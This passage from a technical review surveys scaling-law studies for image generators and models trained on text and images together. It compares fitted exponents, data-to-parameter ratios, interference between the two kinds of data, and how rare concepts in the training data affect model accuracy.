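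*Chimera* (Ge, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), an Adobe Research study of images and video, offers a likely explanation for the different growth rates. Using 36 training runs on 256×256 images with 29 model sizes, Ge, Jiang and colleagues estimated that the best model size grows with compute C at a rate between C^0.48 and C^0.52, depending on which of three fitting methods they used. They then repeated the study without rules for transferring the learning rate across sizes, giving every model the rate tuned on a small one, and the exponent rose to between 0.58 and 0.59. The mismatch between a model and its learning rate varies with size, so it biases the estimated optimum. They estimate that following the resulting law would make a model about twice as large as it should be after a thousandfold increase in compute.

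Liang and colleagues used one learning rate for every model size, and their result of 0.568 is close to the distorted figure. Nobody has rerun their exact models with transfer rules, so the diagnosis remains an inference. But the Abra and Chimera teams, working separately with quite different networks, both found nearly equal growth once they controlled the learning rate.

Tuning also changes how much compute a model needs to reach a given loss. Ge and colleagues built a 2-billion-parameter version of Wan 2.1, an existing video generator, and trained it on the same data as their own model, Chimera. The Wan version needed 4.29 × 10²⁰ FLOPs to reach a loss of 0.149, while Chimera needed 6.27 × 10¹⁹, about a seventh as much. Of the additions to the basic design, the learning-rate rules saved the most compute, cutting it by a factor of 2.4. Gains of this kind add to those the scaling law predicts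 for larger compute budgets.

### Why images take more tokens than text

Image studies agree on a need for more data per parameter than in language models, but their figures vary widely.

| Study | Images | Largest fitted budget (FLOPs) | Best model size grows as | Optimal tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | 256×256 | 6 × 10¹⁸ | C^0.57 | about 270 near 1 billion parameters, text included |
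| Yan and colleagues | 32×32, one token per pixel | 7 × 10¹⁹ | C^0.55 | 200 to 400 or more |
| Ge and colleagues | 256×256 | 2.2 × 10²¹ | C^0.48 to C^0.52 | about 80 to 100 |
| Chickering and colleagues | 512×512 | 10²² | C^0.50 | about 200 |

The ratio for Chimera comes from setting the two weighted terms equal, as in the first section, in its fitted loss formula, L = 0.126 + 5.28/N^0.315 + 33.8/D^0.336. It is only about half the Abra ratio of 165 for images of the same size. One difference is that Chimera is a mixture of experts, and N counts only the parameters that each token activates, which are 2 billion of the final model's 11 billion. With all 11 billion counted, the ratio would be about 15, so the rule of 200 applies at best to networks that use every parameter for every token.

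Two results suggest that image generators need so much data because of the images themselves rather than the diffusion objective. Yan and colleagues trained image models with next-token prediction, the method used for language models, and the models still needed 10 to 20 times as many tokens per parameter as text models. *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) applied diffusion to text and found that the best split of compute used more parameters and fewer tokens than in ordinary language models.

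Yan and colleagues attribute the difference to how much meaning each token carries. The word "cat" implies an animal with fur and whiskers, whereas a pixel of a given colour could belong to a cat, a car or the sky. A token in the Abra models covers 16×16 pixels and carries more meaning than a single pixel, but neighbouring tokens still repeat much of the same information. The resolution results fit this explanation, since cutting the same scene into more tokens raised the number needed.

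Yan and colleagues also tested their forecasts with five times more compute than they used for fitting. They predicted 46.39% accuracy on ImageNet and measured 46.41%. They predicted a score of 244 for completed pictures and measured 240. They are less sure of their projections to 10²⁴ FLOPs, which assume that the exponents hold over another four orders of magnitude. Xinchen Yan is an author of both this study and Abra, so the two are not fully independent.

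### The floor and the untested range

How much image generators can still improve depends on the floor of the loss, which these studies estimate from fits but do not observe. In the Abra fits, the floor ranges from 0 to 0.46, depending on the method and on which models the team includes. The loss is about 0.60 at 10²² FLOPs, so the reducible share ranges from less than a quarter if the floor is 0.46 to almost all of it if the floor is near 0.

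Uncertainty about the loss floor, where progress would end, has little effect on forecasts for the next thousandfold increase in compute. Two of the published Abra fits have floors of 0.005 and 0.46, but both give a loss of about 0.60 at 10²² FLOPs. Extended to 10²⁵ FLOPs, they give 0.54 and 0.56.

The finding that training curves for models of different sizes coincide after rescaling also depends on the floor, because the rescaling subtracts it from every loss. Chickering and colleagues could judge the match against random variation between runs only for the three smallest models, which they trained with four random seeds each.

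Ge and colleagues obtained a more stable fit. Their formula reproduces the measured image losses with a median error of 0.19% and gives a floor of 0.126. Along the best split, the part of the loss above that floor shrinks as C^(−0.16), so halving that part takes about 70 times the compute. This floor is also an extrapolation, valid only if the formula holds. Xu and colleagues' method of estimating the floor directly from the data would be a better check, but neither study used it.

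No Abra model has more than 2 billion parameters, and the largest compute budget, 10²² FLOPs, is about a sixtieth of what Hoffmann and colleagues used to train Chinchilla in 2022. The Abra study covers only pre-training. Developers usually train a generator further afterwards, for example on selected pictures, and the quality of the finished product depends on both stages. Ge and colleagues argue that only the loss should guide pre-training, and that scores such as FID should be left to the later stage because they depend on guidance and on how the sampler works.

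Chickering and colleagues used the same optimiser (the procedure that updates the parameters), text encoder and image encoder throughout, and they expect the optimum to change with other choices. The image encoder may matter most because it determines how many tokens represent an image and how much information each token carries. Replacing it could shift the figure of 200 as much as the change from 256 to 768 pixels did.

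## How models trained on text and images together scale

The Abra models learn only to generate images, but many developers want a single network that learns from text and images together. Such a network uses many of the same parameters for both, so adding images to its training data might weaken or strengthen its language ability. A scaling law for mixed training data has to allow for both possibilities.

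Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, based on more than 250 training runs. For two kinds of data, i and j, in equal amounts, their law has roughly the form

L = (L_i + L_j)/2 − C_ij + A_ij/N^α + B_ij/D^β

- L_i and L_j are the losses that an ordinary scaling law predicts for each kind of data on its own.
- C_ij is the synergy, a fixed saving that arises because one kind of data helps to predict the other.
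- The last two terms stand for competition. When A_ij and B_ij are positive, they add to the loss, but they shrink as the model and the data grow.

Two kinds of data can therefore hurt each other in a small model and help each other in a large one. The scaling law gives a single loss for the pair, so it can't show whether images harm text more than text harms images. Later studies mostly fit a separate law to each kind of data.

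### Models that read images but write only text

Shukor and colleagues trained 457 models with 0.3 to 4 billion active parameters (those used to process each token) on up to 400 billion tokens. The training data was a mix of captioned images, plain text and interleaved documents (web pages with pictures among the paragraphs). The researchers fitted Hoffmann and colleagues' formula to the average loss on held-out examples of all three.

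The fit gave α = 0.301 and β = 0.335, so the best model size grows with compute C as C^0.53 and the best amount of data as C^0.47. Hoffmann and colleagues found exponents of 0.46 and 0.54 for text alone. At the best split between model size and data, the loss falls as C^−0.049, or about 11% for each tenfold increase in compute. This is almost the same rate as for GPT-3, an earlier text-only model from OpenAI, so taking images as input hardly changes how a text predictor scales.

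Loss falls at somewhat different rates for different kinds of document, as C^−0.061 on captions, C^−0.046 on interleaved documents and C^−0.042 on plain text. To test whether the mixture matters, Shukor and colleagues repeated the study with 76 models for each of four recipes. The best amount of data grew as C^0.47 and C^0.49 in the two recipes with the most image tokens per text token, and as C^0.43 and C^0.42 in the other two. With more images in the mixture, it was therefore better to use more of the compute on data, although this pattern did not hold consistently within each pair.

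They also compared models that take in raw image patches with models that have a separate vision encoder, training both from scratch. The loss fell at the same rate in both. The models without an encoder did slightly better at small sizes, trained faster and used less memory for the same compute. The best models with an encoder needed more parameters. The paper's table gives their size exponent as 0.636, but this looks like a misprint, because the fitted α and β imply 0.54, which also matches the reported growth of N/D. The comparison counts all the compute used to train the encoder, so it doesn't directly apply to a developer who already has a good one.

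### Image data has to grow faster than text data

Tong and colleagues studied models that also generate images. They trained networks of several sizes at fixed compute budgets and located the best size twice for each budget, once by the loss on held-out web text and once by the loss on held-out captioned images. In dense networks, which use every parameter for every token, the two losses favoured different splits:

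- For text, N grows as C^0.47 and D as C^0.53, close to Hoffmann and colleagues' result.
- For images, N grows as C^0.37 and D as C^0.63.

A single network has only one size, so the useful comparison is how much data of each kind a network of size N needs. If N grows as C^a, then C grows as N^(1/a). Since D grows as C^b, it follows that

D ∝ N^(b/a)

The exponent b/a is 0.53/0.47 ≈ 1.13 for text and 0.63/0.37 ≈ 1.70 for images, so the ratio of image data to text data grows as N^(1.70 − 1.13) = N^0.57.

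A model with 100 billion parameters therefore needs 100^0.57 ≈ 14 times as many image tokens per text token as a model with 1 billion. At 1 trillion parameters, the factor is 1,000^0.57 ≈ 51. If equal numbers of text and image tokens suited the 1-billion-parameter model, the 1-trillion-parameter model would need about 51 image tokens for each text token.

A developer can train a large dense model on either too few images or far more text than it needs. Tong and colleagues point out that overtraining on text is already common, but they estimate that training a 1-trillion-parameter model on enough images would take more data and compute than developers now use for language models.

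These multiples are very sensitive to the exponents. If the data exponent for images were 0.62, the factor of 51 would drop to 32, and at 0.64 it would rise to 89. The extrapolation is also long, since the paper compares models at 10²¹ FLOPs, while training a dense model with 1 trillion parameters on just 20 tokens per parameter would take 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOPs.

### What a mixture of experts changes

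In each transformer layer, a feed-forward network processes every token separately. A mixture of experts replaces this network with many small networks called experts. A trained router picks a few experts for each token, and the compute depends only on those. Networks built this way are called sparse.

Tong and colleagues kept 1.5 billion parameters active and increased the number of experts from 32 to 1,008, which raised the total from 2.3 billion to 51 billion parameters. Both the text loss and the generated images improved throughout.

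They then repeated the scaling study with 16 times as many experts as each token uses. The data exponent rose from 0.53 to 0.59 for text and from 0.63 to 0.64 for images, which halved the gap between them from 0.10 to 0.05. By the formula above, the ratio of image to text data then grows about 10-fold over a thousandfold increase in active parameters, compared with 51-fold in the dense network.

With a mixture of experts, text needs more data than in a dense network while images need the same amount, so the gap between them narrows. From 1 billion to 1 trillion active parameters, the best amount of text grows about 21,000-fold in the sparse network and 2,400-fold in the dense one. This makes it easier to find one data mixture that suits both text and images, but the model needs more data in total. Shukor and colleagues also found that the best amount of data grows faster with training compute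 C in sparse networks, as C^0.66 with a mixture of experts and C^0.47 without one.

The studies disagree about how the experts specialise. Tong and colleagues counted an expert as a text expert if text tokens were routed to it more than three times as often as image tokens were. Most were text experts, and the later layers had more image and mixed experts. The same experts handled images whether the model was describing or generating them. Shukor and colleagues found that experts specialised most in the first and last layers.

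Khandelwal and colleagues found that experts barely specialised in text or images. They compared how often text and image tokens went to each expert, using a measure that runs from 0 for identical patterns to 1 for entirely different ones. The value was below 0.03 at every model size and fell to 0.003 or 0.004 in the largest model.

Design may explain why experts specialised less in Khandelwal and colleagues' work than in Tong's. Khandelwal's router picks 2 of 16 large experts, while Tong's picks 16 of 256 small ones, which leaves more room for specialists. Khandelwal and colleagues suggest that their training penalty for uneven use of experts also spread tokens across the experts, although Tong's models specialised despite a similar penalty.

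Learned routing did better than fixed rules in both studies that compared them. Shukor and colleagues found it consistently better than assigning experts by token type, and Tong and colleagues found it better than giving text and images separate copies of whole transformer layers.

### How much images cost the text

In one test of whether text and visual data compete, Tong and colleagues trained a baseline on 520 billion tokens of web text and other models on the same amount of text plus 520 billion tokens of visual data. Adding video without captions, sampled at one frame per second, gave a slightly lower loss than the baseline on held-out web text. Adding captioned images gave the highest text loss of any mixture, which they attribute to the wording of the captions.

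On a second collection of text, less like the training data, every mixture, including the one with video, did slightly worse than the text-only baseline. This is a small reservation about an otherwise favorable video result. The comparison also used equal amounts of text, and the model with video trained on twice as many tokens in total. Video did little harm to language performance, but the experiment doesn't show whether the extra compute would have helped more if used on additional text.

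Adding text helped image generation more clearly than adding images helped text. Tong and colleagues trained models on every combination of 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 billion text tokens with the same amounts of image tokens. For a fixed number of image tokens, adding text lowered the image loss and made generated images match their prompts better. This is plausible because the prompts are text.

General data also helped with answering questions about pictures. Models trained on 20 billion tokens of such questions plus 80 billion tokens of text, captioned images or unlabelled video outperformed a model trained on 100 billion tokens of questions alone.

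*Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, from Tencent and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, puts the cost to text in terms of compute. The team trained six mixture-of-experts models, with 71 million to 3 billion active parameters, on 250 billion tokens of text and up to 75 billion tokens of image-text data. These models predict only text. The team fitted the text loss for each mixture with

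L = E + (K_r/C)^β

where r is the ratio of image-text tokens to plain text tokens, and C counts only the compute spent on plain text. The floor E and the exponent β are the same for every mixture, so mixtures differ only in K_r. A mixture then reaches the loss of a text-only model with K_r/K₀ times as much text compute. Multiplying by 1 + r adds the cost of processing the image-text tokens.

| Image-text tokens per 100 text tokens | Text compute needed, compared with text only | Total compute, compared with text only |
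|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95.2% | +4.7% |
| 20 | 91.5% | +9.8% |
| 30 | 89.9% | +16.9% |

If the image-text data had taught the model nothing about plain text, the total would have risen by 10%, 20% and 30%. Better text prediction offset roughly half of the added compute. The return diminished as more tokens were added. The first 10 tokens added a net 4.7 points, the next 10 added 5.1 and the last 10 added 7.1.

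These figures come from fitted curves that assume the same floor and exponent for every mixture. Matching the text-only loss may also require a different model size, so a developer who adds images to an existing recipe may not get the same result. The added documents also contain text, so the recovered half can't be attributed entirely to the images.

Training on images also does little harm to scores on ordinary text benchmarks. Trained on the same amount of plain text, the 3-billion-parameter model averaged 44.8% on 16 text benchmarks when its training data had no images and 46.0% when it had the largest share of images.

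### A law with separate terms for each interaction

Khandelwal and colleagues built the most complete law of this kind. They trained 268 mixture-of-experts models with 457 million to 8.3 billion total parameters on text, images and audio, using up to 150 billion tokens per run. All three kinds of data become sequences of discrete tokens, and the models predict every one of them. For each kind of data m, the law is

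L_m = E_m + A_m/(N·e^(c_m(1−h_m)))^α_m + B_m/(U_m·φ_m·e^(S_m))^β_m

It has the same shape as Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, with N and D replaced by effective amounts:

- h_m is the share of training tokens that belong to m, so 1 − h_m is the share of everything else.
- c_m measures capacity sharing. If it is negative, other data reduce the number of parameters effectively available to m.
- U_m is the number of distinct tokens of kind m, and φ_m converts repeated passes over them into an equivalent amount of new data.
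- S_m measures transfer. It adds up v_k→m·h_k over every other kind of data k, where v_k→m is positive if data of kind k help the model learn m, and negative if they interfere.

This formula, unlike Aghajanyan and colleagues', lets images affect text differently from how text affects images, and it allows any mixture of the two. The fitted capacity coefficients are −0.46 for text and −0.85 for images. The transfer coefficients are −0.56 from images to text and −0.58 from text to images, which suggests that the two interfere with each other about equally.

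The effects are far from equal in a typical mixture, such as one with 90% text tokens and 10% image tokens, because the law multiplies each coefficient by a modality's share of the tokens.

| | Text | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Effective share of the parameters | e^(−0.46 × 0.1) = 96% | e^(−0.85 × 0.9) = 47% |
| Effective share of its data | e^(−0.56 × 0.1) = 95% | e^(−0.58 × 0.9) = 59% |
| Increase in the model-size term | 2% | 47% |
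| Increase in the data term | 2% | 31% |

The increases in loss are relative to training the same network on the same text or image tokens alone. Nearly all of the increase is in the image loss, so someone who monitored only the text loss would conclude that mixing the two does almost no harm.

Much of the penalty on images comes from generating them. Khandelwal and colleagues refitted the image terms separately for understanding (predicting a caption from a picture) and generation (predicting a picture from a caption). The coefficient from text to images was +0.40 for understanding and −0.72 for generation. With these coefficients, text in the 90/10 mixture would make each image token worth about 43% more for understanding and about half as much for generation.

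The result for generation conflicts with Tong and colleagues' finding that extra text improved both the image loss and the generated images. Their networks had separate feed-forward parts for text and images in that experiment, so text and images competed for fewer parameters. Their networks also predicted continuous image features, whereas Khandelwal's models pick each image token from a codebook. Either difference could explain the opposite results, but neither study isolates the cause.

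The studies also conflict on how image data affects text performance. In Khandelwal's law, adding 100 billion image tokens to 1 trillion text tokens cancels the benefit of about 51 billion text tokens, or roughly half a text token per image token. In the Tencent study, adding image-text data reduced the text compute needed by roughly that much. The Tencent models don't predict images, and the added documents are partly text, which makes the gain easier to understand. Adding images may offset part of the compute they require in a model that only takes them as input, but a model that also generates them has to use the same parameters for a harder task.

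The evidence for the transfer coefficients is weaker than for the rest of the law. Removing the capacity terms raised the average fitting error by 38%, but removing all the transfer terms left it essentially unchanged. Only the worst error grew, from 2.2% to 2.6%. The law without transfer also predicted the largest model slightly better than the full law when the fit included the four or five smaller sizes. However, the coefficients between text and images kept their sign when the team refitted the law to random subsets of the runs. Text and images probably do interfere with each other in these models, but the data don't distinguish lost capacity from wasted tokens very well.

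The team tested the law on a new model with 12.6 billion total parameters and 200 billion training tokens. The law predicted the image loss to within 0.1% and the text loss to within 2.5%. These percentages overstate the forecast's accuracy because most of each loss is an irreducible floor. The error on text was 0.06, about 12% of the reducible part of the text loss.

In a harder test, a model already trained on text continued training on a mixture with four times as much image and audio data as text. Its text loss was 7% above the forecast. The law doesn't account for the order of the training data.

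### When to add the images

Liew and colleagues built a law that takes order into account, so it also covers late fusion in their sense, with text-only training first. For each kind of loss, the law is

L = L₀ + A/(D_base)^α ± shift

D_base counts training tokens after converting each kind at an exchange rate. When the model trains on captioned images, a caption-data token is worth 0.44 of a text token for lowering the text loss. A text token is worth only 0.013 of a caption-data token for lowering the caption loss, so text training barely helps the model predict captions. A token from interleaved documents, which are much closer to ordinary text, is worth 0.77 of a text token.

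The rate of 0.44 is similar to the one implied by the Tencent study, where 10 added image-text tokens saved about as much compute as 5 text tokens. The methods differ, but both sets of models predict only text.

The shift is the change in loss caused by a sudden change of mixture. It lowers the caption loss and raises the text loss, and it grows with R, the share of caption data in the new mixture. If a developer has fixed amounts of text and caption data, D_base is the same no matter when the developer adds the images, so timing matters only through the shift. Adding the images later leaves less text to mix with them, which raises R, so the caption loss falls and the text loss rises.

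Experiments on a fixed budget of 56 billion tokens followed this pattern. The table shows the models with 1 billion parameters.

| Text-only steps before images | Share of caption data afterwards | Caption loss | Text loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 0.966 | 3.026 |
| 16,000 | 63% | 0.930 | 3.079 |
| 24,000 | 78% | 0.903 | 3.159 |
| 32,000 | 100% | 0.871 | 5.854 |

In the last row, the model received no plain text after the switch and lost most of its language ability. Keeping even a fifth of the mixture as text prevented most of this damage. The law's fit for text loss excludes the run with no plain text.

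Late fusion's advantage on captions shrinks as models grow. Liew and colleagues fitted the advantage as proportional to N^−0.5, where N is the number of parameters, and found that the penalty on text did not change with N. From 300 million to 1 billion parameters, the gap in caption loss between the earliest and latest fusion schedules fell from 0.159 to 0.095, compared with 0.087 predicted by the fit. To match late fusion on captions, an early-fusion model needed about 39 billion extra caption tokens at the smaller size and 23 billion at the larger one. Late fusion's lower caption loss also brought no consistent gain on vision benchmarks, so Liew and colleagues recommend early fusion.

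Their comparison assumes that the developer does all the training. A company that already has a language model trained on trillions of tokens can reuse it, and late fusion may then require less new training even if the recipe is worse. Shukor and colleagues tested this by starting one model from a 1-billion-parameter language model already trained on more than 2 trillion tokens. A model trained from scratch on text and images could close the gap with longer training, and on captions it needed fewer than 100 billion multimodal tokens to do so.

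### Why the exponents disagree

Developers who want to know how to split a growing budget get different answers depending on which study they consult.

| Study | Network | Loss measured on | Best model size grows as | Best amount of data grows as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shukor and colleagues | Dense | Text in three kinds of document | C^0.53 | C^0.47 |
| Shukor and colleagues | Sparse | Text in three kinds of document | C^0.36 | C^0.66 |
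| Tong and colleagues | Dense | Plain text | C^0.47 | C^0.53 |
| Tong and colleagues | Dense | Images | C^0.37 | C^0.63 |
| Tong and colleagues | Sparse | Plain text | C^0.41 | C^0.59 |
| Tong and colleagues | Sparse | Images | C^0.36 | C^0.64 |
| *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* | Sparse | Plain text | C^0.65 | C^0.35 |
| *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* | Sparse | Text in image-text data | C^0.69 to C^0.62 | C^0.31 to C^0.38 |
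| Khandelwal and colleagues | Sparse | Plain text | C^0.50 | C^0.50 |
| Khandelwal and colleagues | Sparse | Captions and images | C^0.50 | C^0.50 |

Part of the spread in exponents comes from differences in what the models predict, since there is no reason why these tasks should scale at the same rate. The image-related loss in the Tencent study measures how well the model predicts text that accompanies pictures. In Khandelwal's study, it combines captions with image codes. Tong's image loss measures how well the model removes noise from the output of SigLIP 2, an image encoder trained on captioned pictures.

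The image encoding matters too. Shukor's dense models and the Tencent models receive raw patches, Khandelwal's receive symbols from a codebook, and Tong's receive features that already describe the image's content. In the Abra results, changing the number of tokens per image was enough to move the optimum, and these designs also change what each token contains.

Sparse networks favour data over active parameters in both studies that compared them with dense networks, but the exponents in the sparse rows range from C^0.35 to C^0.66 across studies, so sparsity alone can't explain the table. How researchers count parameters also has some effect. Khandelwal and colleagues count all parameters, including the tables that turn tokens into numbers, which make up a large part of their small models. Their total grows 18-fold from the smallest model to the largest, while the active parameters outside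 those tables grow 28-fold. Counting only the active parameters outside the tables would change their balanced split to roughly C^0.54 for the model and C^0.46 for data.

The Tencent figures are the furthest from the usual result for text. The Tencent team measured training loss and took the values for small budgets from partway through longer runs. Yan and colleagues blamed the same practice for skewing early results on images towards model size. The Abra team also used intermediate checkpoints and found a balanced split, but it scored its models on separate images. The Tencent method may therefore explain part of the tilt towards model size, though no one has rerun the models to check.

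Despite these differences, a power law with a floor fits the loss well in every study, including when one network learns from several kinds of data. A larger share of images shifts the best split of compute between model size and data towards data in the Tencent models, and broadly in Shukor's. Tong's comparison of text and image losses points the same way. Khandelwal's fit is the exception, with a balanced split for both text and images. The paper's main table and appendix list different values of α for images, 0.50 and 0.57, but the appendix value only moves the split to about C^0.47 and C^0.53.

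Tong's forecast of a widening gap between image and text data is much less secure. The Abra and Chimera studies, whose models don't predict text, found that model and data grow at nearly the same rate. With the Abra exponents for images and Tong's dense exponents for text, the formula gives a ratio that falls by about half between 1 billion and 1 trillion parameters, instead of rising 51-fold.

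## Whether lower training error brings wider ability

Scaling laws predict loss, but people use models to answer questions about photographs or to generate images from descriptions. A forecast of loss also predicts test scores on these tasks only if the scores follow the loss closely. Otherwise, loss can keep falling as predicted for years while the abilities people want barely improve.

### Test scores also follow smooth curves

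Bu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Universal scaling law*, trained models that use Tong and colleagues' design, in which one transformer predicts text and removes noise from images. The models come in four sizes, from 1.5 to 8 billion active parameters. Each trained on 100 tokens per active parameter, so the largest run used about 28 times as much compute as the smallest.

Throughout training, the team measured the losses, accuracy on eight text benchmarks and three scores for generated pictures: FID, GenEval and DPG-Bench. GenEval uses object-recognition software to check whether a picture contains the objects named in its prompt, in the right number, colour and position. DPG-Bench uses long, detailed prompts and has a vision-language model answer questions about each picture.

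After rescaling, the curves of the four models nearly coincided on each of these measures, apart from a few outliers on single benchmarks. The law can be written as

M(x) = M₀ + Φ(x)·(M_end − M₀)

- x is the fraction of training completed, leaving out a short initial phase.
- M(x) is the loss or score at that point, and M_end is its value at the end of the run.
- M₀ is a fitted constant, the same for every model size.
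- Φ(x) is a curve that all sizes share. It equals 1 at the end of training.

Suppose M₀ is 2.0 and Φ is 1.25 halfway through training. At that point, a model that will finish with a loss of 2.4 has a loss of 2.5, and a larger model that will finish at 2.3 has a loss of 2.375. An ordinary scaling law gives the final loss, M_end, for each model size, and Φ is used to calculate the loss earlier in training.

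Accuracy can't rise above 100%, so Bu and colleagues convert it before fitting:

ℓ = ln((accuracy − a)/(1 − accuracy))

Here a is the accuracy from guessing, for example 0.25 on questions with four options. The table shows how accuracy on such a test changes with equal steps in ℓ.

| ℓ | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| −1 | 45.2% |
| 0 | 62.5% |
| 1 | 79.8% |
| 2 | 91.1% |
| 3 | 96.4% |

The step from 0 to 1 adds 17 points, but the step from 2 to 3 adds only 5. Benchmark scores can therefore seem to stall near the top even though the model is improving as steadily as before.

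The evidence is strongest for text loss. Using language models with 1.2 to 4.2 billion parameters, Bu and colleagues predicted the whole loss curve of a 7-billion-parameter model to within 0.5%. They also forecast the training of MAI-Base-2, a Microsoft language model with 80 billion active parameters. Their fit used Microsoft's law for the final loss, Microsoft's smaller models and the first 3 of 95 checkpoints from the large run. They extrapolated about 130 times in compute, and the forecast final loss was within 0.3% of the real one. By Microsoft's law, most of that loss is irreducible, so the error is roughly 2% of the reducible part.

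For GenEval, DPG-Bench and FID, they showed that the four curves line up, but they did not forecast a larger model's scores. So image scores improve regularly over a 28-fold range of compute when the recipe stays the same. Changing the recipe can break the link, as it did when Liew and colleagues added images late in training.

### A curve that flattened

Test scores sometimes do level off. In *Let ViT Speak*, Fang, Lan and colleagues (2026) trained GenLIP, an image encoder that learns by predicting a picture's caption one token at a time. To test the encoder, they froze it, attached it to a language model and trained the language model to answer questions. They averaged the results of 14 benchmarks on reading documents, answering general questions and writing captions.

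Scores rose steeply as training grew from 1 billion to 4 billion samples. They rose more slowly from 4 billion to 8 billion, with only minor gains on general questions and captions. The test, the model or the data could have caused the slowdown.

The test is the least likely cause, because the largest encoder scored only 45% on VQAv2, a standard set of questions about photographs, after 8 billion samples, which left plenty of room for improvement. Scores on some of the 14 benchmarks do depend mainly on the attached language model, so a better encoder can hardly raise them. On ScienceQA, ten different encoders scored between 75% and 78% with a small language model, and nine of them scored between 85% and 88% with a larger one.

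The table gives the average over all 14 benchmarks for three sizes of encoder, with the smaller language model attached.

| Encoder parameters | After 8 billion samples | After 39 million further samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 billion | 55.2 | 61.5 |
| 0.4 billion | 58.9 | 62.6 |
| 1.1 billion | 60.0 | 65.2 |

Larger encoders did better on the same data. But nearly tripling the encoder from 0.4 to 1.1 billion parameters added only 1.1 points without the extra samples, compared with 2.6 points with them. Without those samples, the larger network apparently had too little data to learn from.

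The 8 billion samples were eight passes over the same 1 billion pairs. Khandelwal and colleagues estimate that a fifth pass is worth 3% of a pass over new data. If that held for GenLIP, passes five to eight together would be worth at most an eighth of one pass over new data, and we would expect a flat curve. But the estimate comes from models that predict image tokens, and GenLIP predicts only captions.

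The 39 million further samples were new pictures with long captions, shown at higher resolution and in their original proportions. They were only about 2% of the tokens in the first stage, yet they added 4 to 6 points. Much of the gain was in reading text in pictures. The smallest encoder rose from 28.9 to 51.1 on OCRBench, a test of that skill, but stayed at about 42 on GQA, a test of general questions. Since Fang and colleagues changed the pictures, captions and resolution together, their experiment can't separate the effects of the three. No one ran GenLIP on 8 billion different pairs. Most likely, this encoder had learned all it could from a particular billion pairs at 224×224 pixels, and the plateau is specific to that dataset.

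### Counting what a model has seen

An average score can also rise while a model fails to learn rare concepts. To look for this, Udandarao and colleagues counted how often each of 4,029 concepts from 27 test datasets appears in the training data. Some of the concepts are class names, such as "tench", a freshwater fish, and others are nouns from the tests' captions and prompts.

They counted these concepts in five public datasets of up to 400 million image-text pairs. To search the captions, they reduced each noun to its dictionary form and indexed which captions contained each word. A two-word concept counted as present if both words appeared in the caption. To search the images, they used a tagging network called RAM++, aided by descriptions written by GPT-4, to estimate whether each concept was visible, and accepted only tags with a probability of at least 0.7. A concept's frequency was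 the number of pairs in which it was found in both the caption and the image.

The team then compared concept frequency with performance in 10 CLIP models and 24 image generators. CLIP classifies a picture by comparing it with a short caption for every class and choosing the closest match. The table gives the average accuracy of one CLIP architecture, trained on four datasets, for concepts grouped by frequency.

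| Training pairs | Not found | 1–10 examples | 10–100 | 100–1,000 | 1,000–10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million (CC-3M) | 4% | 12% | 17% | 27% | 39% |
| 12 million (CC-12M) | 16% | 26% | 32% | 46% | 57% |
| 15 million (YFCC-15M) | 21% | 25% | 30% | 39% | 46% |
| 400 million (LAION-400M) | 52% | 52% | 57% | 61% | 71% |

Along each row, accuracy rises by 6 to 10 points on average for every tenfold increase in examples. At 7 points, a concept with 200 examples and 55% accuracy would need 2 million examples to reach 83%, a number a developer can collect for dogs but not for wormsnakes.

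The comparison across columns is more encouraging. For concepts with 1 to 10 examples, the same architecture scored 12% when trained on 3 million pairs and 52% when trained on 400 million. The rest of the data evidently helps a model learn more from each example, presumably because it has learned from other birds what to look for in a bird. In the formula accuracy ≈ a + b·log₁₀(f), the constant a therefore rises with the size of the dataset. The earlier calculation, in which doubling the crawl adds only 0.3b points, assumes that a stays fixed, so it understates the gain from a larger crawl.

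The columns don't compare the same concepts, because a concept that appears five times in 400 million pairs would usually be missing from a set of 3 million. The counts are also too low, because the method misses cases such as a wormsnake captioned "a snake". This undercounting probably explains part of the 52% accuracy on concepts with no recorded examples.

### Limits of the frequency argument

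Udandarao and colleagues ran substantial controls, with near-copies of the test images removed and with synthetic data. Removing the near-copies took out 50 million of 200 million pairs and made the model much less accurate overall, but the trend remained. The trend also held for CLIP models trained with modified objectives.

None of these checks varies only the number of wormsnakes, so rare things may still simply be harder to tell apart.

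The evidence on image generators is weaker than the evidence on CLIP. The main measure was an aesthetic score, which estimates how attractive people would find a picture. A picture can score well even if it doesn't match the prompt. CLIPScore, which compares the picture with the prompt, showed a similar trend, but existing human ratings did not show it consistently.

The team therefore ran its own small study. They asked Stable Diffusion 1.4 for headshots of 360 public figures, chosen to cover a wide range of frequencies, and six volunteers compared the results with reference photographs. Accuracy again rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of mentions. Faces are a favourable case for the argument, because training on other faces doesn't show a model what a particular person looks like, whereas a generator that has seen many birds can at least guess how a new species would look from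 a description.

The generators are also old. They have 0.4 to 4.3 billion parameters and include several versions of Stable Diffusion, which much larger systems have since replaced.

Udandarao and colleagues built "Let It Wag!", a dataset of 130,000 photographs of 290 concepts, to test rare concepts directly. The concepts are among the least frequent in LAION-400M, where they have a median of about 98 examples each. Many are birds, snakes or aircraft models. The team collected only photographs posted after January 2023, to limit overlap with training data, and checked the labels by hand. Researchers were still using the set to test rare concepts in 2026, for example in *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training*.

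The results for 40 CLIP models show how performance on rare concepts changes as a family of models grows. The models in the first four rows of the table were trained on the same 2 billion image-text pairs, so the frequency of any given concept is the same for all four. ImageNet tests more common concepts.

| Training data | Parameters | ImageNet | "Let It Wag!" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B | 151 million | 66.6% | 41.8% | 24.8 |
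| LAION-2B | 428 million | 75.3% | 51.0% | 24.2 |
| LAION-2B | 986 million | 77.9% | 59.0% | 18.9 |
| LAION-2B | 2.5 billion | 80.1% | 63.5% | 16.6 |
| DataComp-DFN (filtered) | 986 million | 83.4% | 71.9% | 11.5 |

Making the model 17 times larger, with no new photographs, raised accuracy by 22 points on rare concepts and by 14 on ImageNet. Better data also helped. Of two models with 986 million parameters, the one trained on filtered data beat the one trained on LAION-2B by 13 points on rare concepts and by 5.5 on ImageNet. How often a concept appears in the crawl therefore doesn't set a fixed limit on how well a model can recognise it.

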